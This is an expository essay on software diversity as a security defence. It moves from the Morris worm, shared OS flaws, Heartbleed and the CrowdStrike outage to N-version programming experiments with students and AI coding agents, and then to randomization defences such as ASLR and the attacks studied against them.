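The Morris worm of November 1988, named after Robert Morris, the student who wrote it, is an example of Cowan's problem of an attacker who prepares for more than one system. It infected Sun 3 workstations and VAX machines, both running versions of UNIX derived from Berkeley's. The worm first sent a short program as source code, which the victim's compiler translated for that machine. This program then fetched two compiled versions of the worm, one for each kind of computer, and tried them in turn. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) found in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that the worm did not try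 to identify the machine first.

Morris could reuse much of the attack on both VAX and Sun machines. The worm got in through a debugging option in the mail program sendmail and by guessing passwords, which depends more on the users than on the machine. It also overran a memory buffer in finger, a service that gives out information about users. This exploit worked only on the VAX and crashed the service on a Sun. In *The Internet Worm*, Spafford (1989) judged that a working Sun version would have taken only hours to write. He also noted that the worm could transfer up to 20 files but used only three, so its design allowed for more platforms.

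Cowan estimated that a second system doubles an attacker's work, but here it seems to have added much less. Eichin and Rochlis still listed "Diversity is good" among their lessons, because most of the 60,000 or so computers on the Internet were never in danger. Nobody knows exactly how many the worm infected. Many newspapers printed a figure of 6,000, which reporters got by taking a guess that 10% of the machines at MIT were infected and applying it to the whole Internet.

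### Flaws that operating systems have in common

The Sun and VAX machines had different processors but had inherited the same mail program. How often different operating systems share flaws therefore matters, and Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011) tried to measure this from public records in *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*. They used reports in NIST's National Vulnerability Database from 1994 to September 2010, covering 11 systems from the BSD, Solaris, Linux and Windows families. After discarding disputed or overly vague entries, they had 1,887 flaws, which they sorted by hand according to the part of the system each affected.

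They then counted the flaws that each of the 55 possible pairs shared. The strictest count included only flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network on a server without extra applications. More than half the pairs shared at most one such flaw. The pairs below show how much the number of shared flaws depends on common ancestry.

| Pair | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
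| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 178 | 109 | 81 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 60 | 87 | 32 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 25 | 58 | 11 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 60 | 109 | 2 |
| Solaris and Windows 2003 | 103 | 109 | 1 |
| Debian and Windows 2003 | 25 | 109 | 0 |

About three quarters of the flaws in Windows 2003 were also in Windows 2000, so an owner would have gained little protection by running both. The choice of applications matters too. Debian and Red Hat shared 61 flaws counting everything that came with the systems, but 26 without the applications. Across all pairs of systems, excluding applications and flaws that need local access cut the overlap by 56% on average.

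The researchers wanted to know whether such records could help someone build an intrusion-tolerant system, which keeps working correctly even if an attacker controls some of its servers. A typical design uses four servers and tolerates the loss of one. They used the flaws reported up to 2005 to pick systems, then checked how those choices would have done from 2006 on.

Debian had the fewest flaws in the first period, so it was the best choice for four identical servers. In the second period, which lasted almost five years, nine flaws turned up in Debian, and each would have exposed all four servers. The most diverse group (Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD) did far better. Only one flaw in the second period affected more than one of these systems. It affected two, which would still be enough to defeat a setup that tolerates the loss of only one server.

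Two flaws affected six of the systems, because those six had implemented the same network protocols in similar ways. A third, in the design of TCP, the protocol that carries most Internet traffic, affected nine. Geer had accepted common protocols as long as different programs implemented them. His distinction between protocols and programs holds for most flaws, but running different programs does not protect against an error in the protocol they all follow.

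These counts cover only reported flaws, but unreported ones are a greater danger to a critical system. The team's later article, *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2013), explains that the system's owner will probably have installed every available patch, so an attacker needs an unpublished flaw. If the four servers have no flaws in common, he needs two at the same time. The vendor may patch the first while he is still looking for the second, so diversity can undo his earlier work as well as delay him.

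Garcia and colleagues counted only published flaws, and unpublished ones may overlap more. Even the published count may be too low if people who find a flaw in one system do not check the others. Vague reports could also hide overlap, and about 60% of the entries the team discarded concerned Solaris and OpenSolaris. On the other hand, the team assumed that one exploit would work on every system with a shared flaw, which is pessimistic because an attacker may have to write a separate exploit for each. The database also does not record how often attackers used a flaw. The team called its results promising but not definitive. The results support choosing systems from different families more strongly than they support any particular estimate of risk.

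### One library inside many products

Programs from different companies can also share a flaw because they include the same library, a package of ready-made code. Heartbleed, which researchers disclosed in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts network connections. An attacker could overstate the amount of data in a request, and the library would fill the gap in its reply with up to 64 kilobytes from the server's memory. The leaked data could include passwords or the server's secret key.

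Apache and nginx are web servers built by separate teams, but both commonly used OpenSSL. An attacker exploiting a flaw in OpenSSL could have stolen data from both with the same request, even at a company that ran one of each and thought its servers were diverse.

Microsoft's web server used Microsoft's own encryption code and didn't have the flaw. Servers with older versions of OpenSSL were also unaffected, because version 1.0.1 introduced the error in 2012. Garcia and colleagues likewise compared releases of Debian and Red Hat from different years and found that most had no flaws in common. But running old versions for the sake of diversity is risky, because their flaws are often public.

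Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to log events. If a vulnerable program logged a message an attacker had written in a certain form, the library could download and run the attacker's code. Log4j often came inside other libraries, so many companies did not know which of their products contained it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the episode, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Because products from different vendors can contain the same library, an owner who wants products that fail separately needs a list of what each one contains.

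### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike disabled about a hundred times as many machines as Slammer had infected, with no attacker involved. Its program Falcon watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a small file meant to help Falcon recognize new methods of attack. Computers that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted.

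CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that already had it. Technicians often had to start each computer in recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights over five days.

According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the cause was that one part of Falcon expected 21 input values and another supplied only 20. Earlier files had never required Falcon to read the 21st value, so the error went unnoticed. The new file did, and Falcon tried to read memory beyond the end of the list. CrowdStrike's program for checking files before release was built on the same mistaken assumption, so it let the new file through.

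The CrowdStrike outage was a common-mode failure, not a cascade, because no computer passed the faulty file to another. CrowdStrike's distribution system delivered it directly to each one, which is more efficient than spreading from machine to machine as a worm does. Only computers running both Windows and Falcon crashed. Macs and Linux machines running Falcon kept working, and so did Windows machines with other security products. A company could therefore have kept part of its operations going by using a second operating system or a second security product on some of its machines.

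Falcon ran on a small share of all Windows computers, but many of its customers were airlines, banks and hospitals. A cap on any one operating system's share, such as the 50% that Geer and colleagues proposed, might have reduced the number of crashes, but it would not have addressed this concentration. Airlines that depended on Falcon for their Windows machines would still have had the same problem on those machines. Like the firewalls that Witty attacked, Falcon was a product that customers had installed for protection, and it needed deep access to work.

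Afterward, CrowdStrike added a check on the number of inputs and improved its testing. It also began releasing such files in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and gave customers more control over when they received them. Microsoft started work on a way for security products to run outside the kernel, where an error is less likely to crash the whole computer.

Releasing a file in stages creates diversity over time, because some machines get the new version before others. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected machines and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However, machines in later stages wait longer for protection against new attacks. Geer recommended in his Lawfare essay updating faster than opponents can retool, but a vendor that updates every customer at once spreads its mistakes just as fast.

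If half of CrowdStrike's customers had used a competitor that was just as likely to send out a bad file, there would be twice as many outages on average, each half as large, so the average number of crashed machines would stay the same. This is better if the greatest danger is that every airline stops at once, but worse for an airline that installs both products and cannot fly unless all its machines work.

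### The missing comparison

The spread model estimates what would have happened in January 2003 if half the databases had been a different product, but nobody can rerun the outbreak to check. The model also assumes that the attacker would have written the same worm. With two common databases to attack, Slammer's author might have included an exploit for each, as Morris did in part, or might have put more effort into the weaker one. The model can't predict which, and the outcomes are very different. If the worm had carried working exploits for both products, replacing half the databases would not have protected any machines.

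The records of shared flaws have a similar weakness, because the number of reports depends on how hard people look. OpenSolaris had only 31 valid entries in the data Garcia and colleagues used, compared with 481 for Windows 2000, but it was also newer and less widely used. If it had replaced half the Windows servers, researchers and attackers would have examined it much more closely and probably found more flaws, including some shared with other systems.

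Famous outbreaks are also a biased sample. People rarely name or write papers about a worm that dies out for lack of victims, so the cases where diversity worked best are the hardest to find. The CrowdStrike outage allows a fairer comparison because both Macs and Windows machines were running Falcon that day, but it shows only which machines that particular file could crash. We cannot estimate from it how often two separately written security products would fail together, because that requires testing many programs written for the same task on the same inputs.

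## Experiments with independently written programs, by people and by AI agents

N-version programming begins with separate teams writing programs from the same requirements, and those programs can be used for such a test. Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, a professor at UCLA, proposed it in the 1970s. Hardware engineers already ran several copies of a circuit and took a vote on their outputs, and the two researchers hoped that a vote among different programs would protect against design mistakes too.

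If three programs fail independently, each on 1 input in 1,000, a majority of them fails on about 3 inputs in a million. With five programs, a majority fails on about 1 in 100 million. Some people concluded from these figures that the individual programs would not need to be very good. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a proposal to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

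### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simplified missile defense system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions (such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size), and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

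The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson ran the resulting 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine, on the same one million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a well-tested reference program.

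Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given the programs' individual failure rates, independence would have produced about 127 such cases. Knight and Leveson measured the gap with

*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*))

where *K* is the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed, *n* is the number of tests, and *P* is the chance of such a case under independence. A *z* above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and theirs was 100.51.

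Shared teaching does not explain the result. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been 0.3 inputs.

Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Other programs failed on the same inputs because of mistakes that looked unrelated.

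Voting still prevented more than 90% of failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs with a vote, or about 700 and 40 failures per million. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have left about 1 failure per million, so the actual rate was 30 to 40 times what the theory predicted.

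### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis and several of his former students rejected the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's reply quotes their objections. Avizienis blamed a "casual programming process" and argued that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted for testing. He also pointed to a later UCLA experiment in which six teams each used a different language. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

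Knight and Leveson answered that independence should be judged by whether programs fail on the same inputs, not by counting identical faults. The UCLA team had not published a test for such shared failures. Knight and Leveson also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed which algorithms to use, leaving the teams little room to differ. Their own specification described only what the program had to do.

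The critics' best evidence was a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. The team that analyzed it, which included the critic John Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002. But all these experiments used small programs written by students, so results might differ for professionals working on large systems.

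Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure. If two of three programs fail but give different wrong answers, the vote produces no majority, so the system can detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard a program that always aborts would be perfectly reliable. The right definition depends on whether the system can stop safely. In their 1986 paper, Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turns the signals red when its two programs disagree, so trains stop and wait. An aircraft that needs its flight controls has no comparable way to stop safely.

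How much testing can show also depends on how reliable the software must be. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the protection software for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed to fail once in 10,000 demands. Testing can provide useful evidence at that level. For flight controls on passenger aircraft, the usual limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or more than 110,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at such low failure rates.

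### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(*x*) be the fraction of all the programmers who might do the job whose programs would fail on input *x*. If two of them, picked at random, work separately, the chance that both programs fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs the system will meet gives

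P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate of one program, so (E[θ])² would be the probability that both programs fail if their failures were independent. The variance of θ is positive unless all inputs are equally hard. If one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Keeping the teams apart, as Avizienis wanted, cannot remove this effect.

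Adding programs to a majority vote makes failure less likely on inputs that a minority of programmers would get wrong, but more likely on inputs that most would get wrong. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, for example, a majority of three programs will fail on it 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68% of the time.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs written by different methods. The chance that both programs fail is the product of the two methods' average failure rates plus a covariance, the same form as Littlewood and Strigini's formula for attacks. The covariance is negative if each method tends to do well where the other does badly. Suppose a system meets only two inputs, X and Y, equally often. Programs written by method A have a 0.08 chance of failing on X and 0.02 on Y,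 and for method B the chances are reversed. Each method's average failure rate is 0.05, so if failures were independent, the chance that both programs fail would be 0.0025.

| Pair of programs | Both fail on X | Both fail on Y | Average | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both by method A | 0.0064 | 0.0004 | 0.0034 | +0.0009 |
| One by each method | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | −0.0009 |

Two programs written by the same method fail together more often than independent programs would, while a mixed pair, with one program from each method, fails together less often. Even if method B's programs were twice as likely to fail on each input, the mixed pair would fail together slightly less often (with probability 0.0032) than two programs written by method A.

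This is forced diversity, which means choosing methods because they differ. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, also found that it can in theory make programs fail together less often than if their failures were independent. But nobody can tell from the theory which methods have opposite weaknesses, so somebody has to test them. Knight and Leveson recommended following hardware designers, who look for common causes of failure and change their designs to remove them.

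### The same task, forty years later

AI coding agents, which write and correct programs with little supervision, have made it easy to produce many versions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave such agents Knight and Leveson's original specification. They combined 23 models, running in five agent systems, with three programming languages, for 69 attempts. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 random tests and went on to the million-input trial.

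| | Students | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387.44 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 127 | 115.36 |
| *z* | 100.51 | 29.20 |
| Average failures of three programs with a vote | about 40 | 130.99 |

The AI-written programs were better on average than the students' programs, and their count of shared failures was closer to what would be expected if programs failed independently. Yet voting reduced their failures only to a third, compared with about a seventeenth for the students' programs. The count doesn't reflect this difference because an input that makes two programs fail is counted the same as one that makes 18 fail.

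In the student experiment, no input caused more than eight programs to fail. The figures that Ron and colleagues report, 429 shared cases and an average of 130.99, fit a much more concentrated pattern. In that pattern, 18 of the 21 flawed programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, two others both failed on another 10, and the last failed alone.

The main shared mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points are almost in a line, that circle is enormous, even though a much smaller one could contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed at all.

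Ron and colleagues then tried every possible set of three programs. Of the 17,296 sets, 11,844, or 68%, had no failures under majority vote. That figure is weaker evidence for voting than it appears, because 10,296 of those sets contain at least two of the 27 flawless programs, which outvote the third whatever it does. The other 1,548 sets had no failures because their flawed programs never failed together. Of these, 1,512 contain one flawless program and two flawed ones, and 36 contain three flawed programs.

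The fall in average failures also depends heavily on one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for more than half of all the failures by single programs. Without it, the average would be 173 for one program and, if the pattern above is right, about 123 for three with a vote. Voting protects well against accidentally choosing the worst program, but much less well against a mistake that many programs share.

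The versions are more useful if the system can stop when they disagree, as the Swedish signals did. If two programs in a set have the circle mistake, they outvote the correct one, but the disagreement still shows that something is wrong. Only the 816 sets made up entirely of programs from the group of 18, fewer than 5% of all sets, could give a unanimous wrong answer.

These results come from one task, with one program for each combination of model, agent system and language. The specification has been public since 1986, so the models may have seen solutions to it during training. That could have improved the programs or caused them to share mistakes.

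### Two hundred and twenty-four problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming contest problems, in five languages and with three kinds of prompt. The team left out problems that nearly all or hardly any programs could solve. It also discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated votes among groups of three and five of the remaining programs.

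The team measured what share of the gain expected from voting, if failures were independent, was actually achieved. Suppose 80% of single programs are fully correct, and voting would raise this to 90% if failures were independent. If voting actually raises it to 84%, the share is 0.4. The table gives this share for each kind of set.

| How the programs in a set were chosen | Three programs | Five programs |
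|---|---|---|
| All sets | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models made the most difference. Changing the prompt made hardly any, even though one of the three prompts asked for an unconventional solution, so telling a model to be different does not seem to be enough. Results also depended on which models were paired. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. For one pair of weaker models, voting among five programs made the results worse.

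Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five. These averages are hard to reconcile with the team's separate count that about 68% of the retained programs passed every test, so they are more useful for comparing kinds of diversity than for predicting a real system's reliability.

No combination of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 alone, and the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. When the best model for a task is known, using it alone may be cheaper and more reliable than having several models vote. But benchmark scores show which model is best only for problems like those in the benchmark.

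Some departure from independence is unavoidable. The calculation treats all of a problem's tests as equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts shared failures whenever their difficulty varies. To limit this effect, Nogueira and colleagues analyzed ordinary and extreme inputs separately. They found that 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on extreme inputs.

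The team also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. In one problem, programs had to determine whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, instead of checking how the values were arranged. Comparing only their failures would make these programs look more diverse than they are.

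The stronger a model was, the less its failures resembled those of other models. The team did not test the largest models available, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for those models.

### When the specification is at fault

All the programs in a vote are usually written from the same specification. If the specification leaves out something important, every team can follow it correctly and still produce a system that fails. The programs will agree, so voting does not reveal the mistake. These experiments could not detect it either, because they compared the programs with a reference built to the same specification. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that people therefore have to keep authority over the specification, even where different AI models check one another's work.

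Teams may interpret an ambiguous specification in different ways. If they do, their programs will produce different results, which can help someone find the unclear passage. But most teams may choose the same wrong interpretation.

Knight and Leveson tried to keep ambiguities in the specification from causing shared faults. They rewrote the specification before giving it to their students, because an earlier project using the same task had run into ambiguities. They answered questions by email and told all the students when a question revealed a general flaw in the specification. In their opinion, none of the shared faults came from the specification. Nogueira and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence that programs fail together partly because programmers interpret ambiguous specifications the same way.

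Ron and colleagues did find an ambiguity in it. A program can measure the same angle as 170° or, in the other direction, as 190°. Checking whether the first is below 175° should give the same answer as checking whether the second is above 185°. But the programs had to use a comparison function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal, and its tolerance depends on the size of the numbers, so the two checks can give different answers when an angle is extremely close to the limit.

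They also say that most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification, which is harder to accept. The circle mistake caused most of the shared failures, and the question of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size is perfectly clear, but the programs got the geometry wrong. A clearer specification might have prevented this by warning about points that are almost in a line, but that would have meant telling programmers how to solve the problem.

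Separate specifications could help if different people write them. Knight and Leveson describe an experiment in which Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications, each in a different language. The same person wrote all three, so any misunderstanding of the task could have ended up in each.

### Random inputs and chosen inputs

All these experiments measure how often programs fail on inputs that nobody chose to cause trouble, which is the right measure for accidents. The circle mistake affected only 419 inputs in a million, so a system that contained it would rarely fail by chance. But an attacker who found one of those inputs could use it to make the system fail every time.

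Littlewood and Strigini's formula therefore averages over attacks, and a test on random inputs cannot supply its numbers, because attackers concentrate on whatever works.

Diversity can help more against an attacker than against accidents, depending on what the attacker knows. In the example with two methods, suppose he knows which inputs are hard but has not seen the programs. Against two programs by method A, he would choose X, and both would fail with a probability of 0.0064, nearly twice the average for random inputs. Against one program by each method, the probability that both fail is at most 0.0016, whichever input he chooses.

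An attacker who can get copies of the programs and test them needs to find only one input that makes a majority of them fail. By that standard, voting helped the AI-written programs much less. It cut the average number of failures by two thirds, but the proportion of systems that failed on at least one of the million random inputs fell by just over a quarter, from 44% of single programs to 32% of sets of three. Some of the other systems may fail on inputs that were not tested.

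Even this comparison covers only wrong answers, such as errors about a circle, which do not let anyone take over a computer. Nobody in these experiments tried to break into the programs or write an exploit that worked on several of them. An attacker who knows which public models wrote the versions could also ask the same models for more programs and study those for shared mistakes, an advantage the students' programs did not offer.

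## Attack tests on randomized software

Artificial diversity uses a tool to vary the copies of a program, so it does not need separate authors. Since the 1990s researchers have built such tools and then broken into the programs they produced. Their attacks measured how much an attacker has to learn about a particular copy before an exploit works on it, which the voting experiments could not measure.

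### One program in many forms

In 1993 Frederick Cohen proposed program evolution, his term for automatically producing equivalent programs. *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution*, a set of University of Auckland lecture slides on his article, gives his definition, under which two programs are equivalent if identical sequences of inputs produce identical sequences of outputs. They can still differ in speed, size and every internal detail. Cohen thought attacks succeed largely because defenses don't change. He expected that an attack that defeats one evolved version of a program might fail on another, and that each version would be harder to analyze.

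The definition also limits the benefit, since equivalent programs share every logic error. Read strictly, it would even preserve attacks, because an input that takes over one copy would have to do the same to all the others.

A programming language specifies some of what a program does and leaves the rest to the compiler, such as where in memory each variable goes. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) argued that as many of these unspecified details as possible should vary at random from copy to copy. Many exploits depend on such details. In a buffer overflow, for example, the attacker sends more data than the program has reserved room for, and the excess overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. Copies with different memory layouts handle ordinary input the same way, but the excess overwrites different data in each.

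To test the idea, they changed a compiler so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of random padding, in steps of 8, to every large enough item on the stack, a region of memory. A known exploit for a Linux printing program stopped working. The padding increased stack use by 10 to 15% and caused no noticeable slowdown in the two programs they timed. However, eight possible sizes give only 3 bits of entropy, so an attacker who knew about the padding could expect to guess the size for any one item within a few tries. The exploit was also older than the defense, so the test is weak evidence of how well the defense would work against attackers who adapt.

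Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues (2003), in *Randomized instruction set emulation to disrupt binary code injection attacks*, applied randomization to machine language. Each program gets its own set of instruction codes, which an emulator translates while the program runs. If an attacker injects code written in the ordinary machine language, the emulator turns it into gibberish.

Compiler-made variants are meant to disrupt the attacker's preparation. In *SoK*, a 2014 survey of automated diversity, Larsen, Homescu and colleagues point out that an attacker can normally download an identical copy of the victim's software and study it for as long as he likes. Giving every customer a different copy was impractical for a long time, but Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) thought cloud computing had made the copies cheap to produce and the Internet had made them easy to deliver.

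ASLR spread furthest. Versions for Linux and OpenBSD came first, and in March 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would have it. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Geer felt "total vindication" because Microsoft, which he had criticized, was now building diversity into its own monoculture. *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (Snow, Monrose and colleagues, 2013) reported that nearly all modern operating systems used ASLR by then.

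| Method | What the attacker no longer knows | What all copies still share |
|---|---|---|
| Stack padding | How far a buffer is from the data he wants to overwrite | The program's instructions and logic |
| Instruction-set randomization | Which codes the program will accept as instructions | The program's own code, which he may be able to reuse |
| ASLR | Where each large block of memory begins | The arrangement inside each block |
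| Compiler-made variants | The exact instructions and their positions | What the program does with valid input |

None of these methods changes the program's logic or design, so they don't stop attacks that exploit either. Randomizing memory could have stopped the Morris worm's overflow of the finger service, but not its use of sendmail's debugging option or its guessing of passwords. In the more recent Log4Shell attacks, a copy of Log4j with a shuffled memory layout would still have run the attacker's code. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that many security holes lie in the parts of a program's behavior that randomization leaves unchanged.

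### Guessing a 16-bit secret

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) ran the best-known test of ASLR, described in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*. They attacked the Apache web server on a Linux machine that used PaX, a version of ASLR. Apache had no known overflow at the time, so they added one modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle product.

The machine used 32-bit addresses, but PaX could not randomize all 32 bits. Twelve of them give the position within a page, the unit in which the system handles memory, and PaX left another four unchanged so that programs could still reserve large blocks. That left 16 random bits, or 65,536 possible positions, for the area that holds shared libraries. The stack's position had 24 random bits, but the team found an attack that didn't require knowing it. The strength of the defense therefore depended on which positions the attacker had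 to know. An older attack that needed the stack's position would have faced 25 random bits even if the attacker could work out the two positions separately.

A wrong guess crashed the process that was handling the request, and Apache replaced it with another that had the same layout. The attacker could therefore rule out each wrong position for good. If the right one is equally likely to be anywhere among *N* = 2<sup>16</sup> positions, the expected number of guesses is

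(1 + 2 + … + *N*) / *N* = (*N* + 1) / 2 ≈ 32,768

In ten trials the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810 seconds. That works out to roughly 150 guesses a second. More entropy would have the following effect if the guessing rate stayed the same and the layout stayed fixed:

| Random bits | Average number of guesses | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 524,288 | 58 minutes |
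| 28 | 134 million | 10 days |
| 40 | 550 billion | 115 years |

Shacham and colleagues thought a 32-bit system could randomize at most 20 bits at runtime, while a 64-bit system could randomize at least 40. They recommended moving to 64 bits, which adds far more protection than re-randomizing the layout after every guess, because re-randomizing only doubles the expected number of guesses.

The trial conditions favored the attacker, since the two machines shared a fast local network and the server handled up to 150 connections at once. With a slower network or fewer simultaneous connections, the attack would have taken considerably longer than 216 seconds, but it probably still would have succeeded if nobody was monitoring the server.

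These times are for breaking into one chosen machine. An attacker who will accept any machine can do much better by spreading guesses across many. If he sends one guess to each of a million vulnerable servers with 16-bit layouts, he can expect to take over about 15 of them, and each of the others will have only one process crash. With 40 bits, his chance of taking over at least one server is about one in a million. Low-entropy diversity can therefore protect most of a population while almost guaranteeing that some machines are compromised, so it doesn't help where one breach is enough to cause the harm.

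Shacham and colleagues concluded that the only benefit of ASLR on 32-bit machines was "a small slowdown in worm propagation speed". That slowdown may be worth more than they suggested. Early in the Slammer worm's spread, each infected machine found a new victim about every 14 seconds. Suppose it had needed another 216 seconds to guess each victim's layout, and had worked on one victim at a time. The number of infected machines would have doubled every few minutes instead of every 8.5 seconds, and the worm would have needed most of an hour to reach 75,000 machines. Many sites began blocking Slammer within an hour, so some of them might have blocked it in time. But a worm that attacked several machines at once would have spread faster.

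Tens of thousands of crashes should also reveal the attack. The developers of PaX suggested a monitor that detects crashes and reacts, but Shacham and colleagues saw no good way for it to react. An administrator needs longer than the attack's 216 seconds to work out what is going on. If the monitor shuts the server down, anyone who can crash the program can take the site offline, and reports from 2000 put Amazon's losses at about $180,000 per hour of downtime. Blocking the source of the guesses fails if they come from a botnet in which no machine connects twice. These objections are strong for an online shop, where downtime is expensive, but the owner of a server full of medical records might well prefer the shutdown.

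### Leaks

More bits make a secret harder to guess, but they don't help if the program gives it away. ASLR moves a whole library as one block, so the address of any function in it is

address = usual starting point + position within the library + random shift

Anyone with a copy of the library knows the first two terms, so they can use one leaked address to calculate the shift and locate everything else in the library. This works whether the shift has 16 bits or 40.

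The attacker gets such an address from a memory disclosure, a flaw that makes a program reveal parts of its memory, as Heartbleed did. Shacham and colleagues already knew of one such attack on PaX in 2004. The natural response was to randomize at a finer grain, changing the distances between functions and even between single instructions, so that a single address would reveal very little.

Snow and colleagues tested fine-grained randomization in a stronger form than any operating system offered. They assumed a defense that shuffles functions and smaller blocks of code, substitutes instructions, and moves each instruction separately, repeating all this every time the program starts. They rejected the assumption that an attacker can read the program's memory only once. A flaw that discloses memory can often be used repeatedly, and their software used one to learn the layout of the running copy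 and automatically adapt the attack to it. The software worked with a real exploit for Internet Explorer. They concluded that fine-grained randomization, even perfectly implemented, might be no more effective than the ordinary kind, which attackers were already getting around.

This failure is more serious than the one in 2004, because adding more possible layouts doesn't fix it. The attacker prepared the attack once, and a program tailored it to each target during the attack, whereas diversity was supposed to make him prepare separately for every copy. *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes the technique as effectively bypassing most fine-grained ASLR.

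Researchers had done little to prepare for this. According to the survey by Larsen and colleagues, by 2014 they had studied automated diversity against every class of attack in the survey except information leaks and side channels. A side-channel attack infers a secret from something observable, such as how long an operation takes. The survey also lists disclosure attacks among the unresolved problems.

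The attacker still needs a leak. On a 64-bit machine, someone who can corrupt memory but not read it faces the 40-bit search, and ASLR may stop the attack. An attack that required one flaw now usually requires two. The two flaws are not always independent, because the same careless code may contain both. Shacham and colleagues also cite a method for turning certain overflows into leaks, in which case one flaw is enough.

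### Variants with nothing to hide

Since secrets can leak, a group at the University of Virginia looked for a kind of diversity that works even if the attacker knows everything about it. The group included John Knight, whose experiment with Leveson had shown that separately written programs share failures. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that runs two or more deliberately different copies of a program side by side and sends each input to all of them. A monitor compares their behavior and stops them if they diverge.

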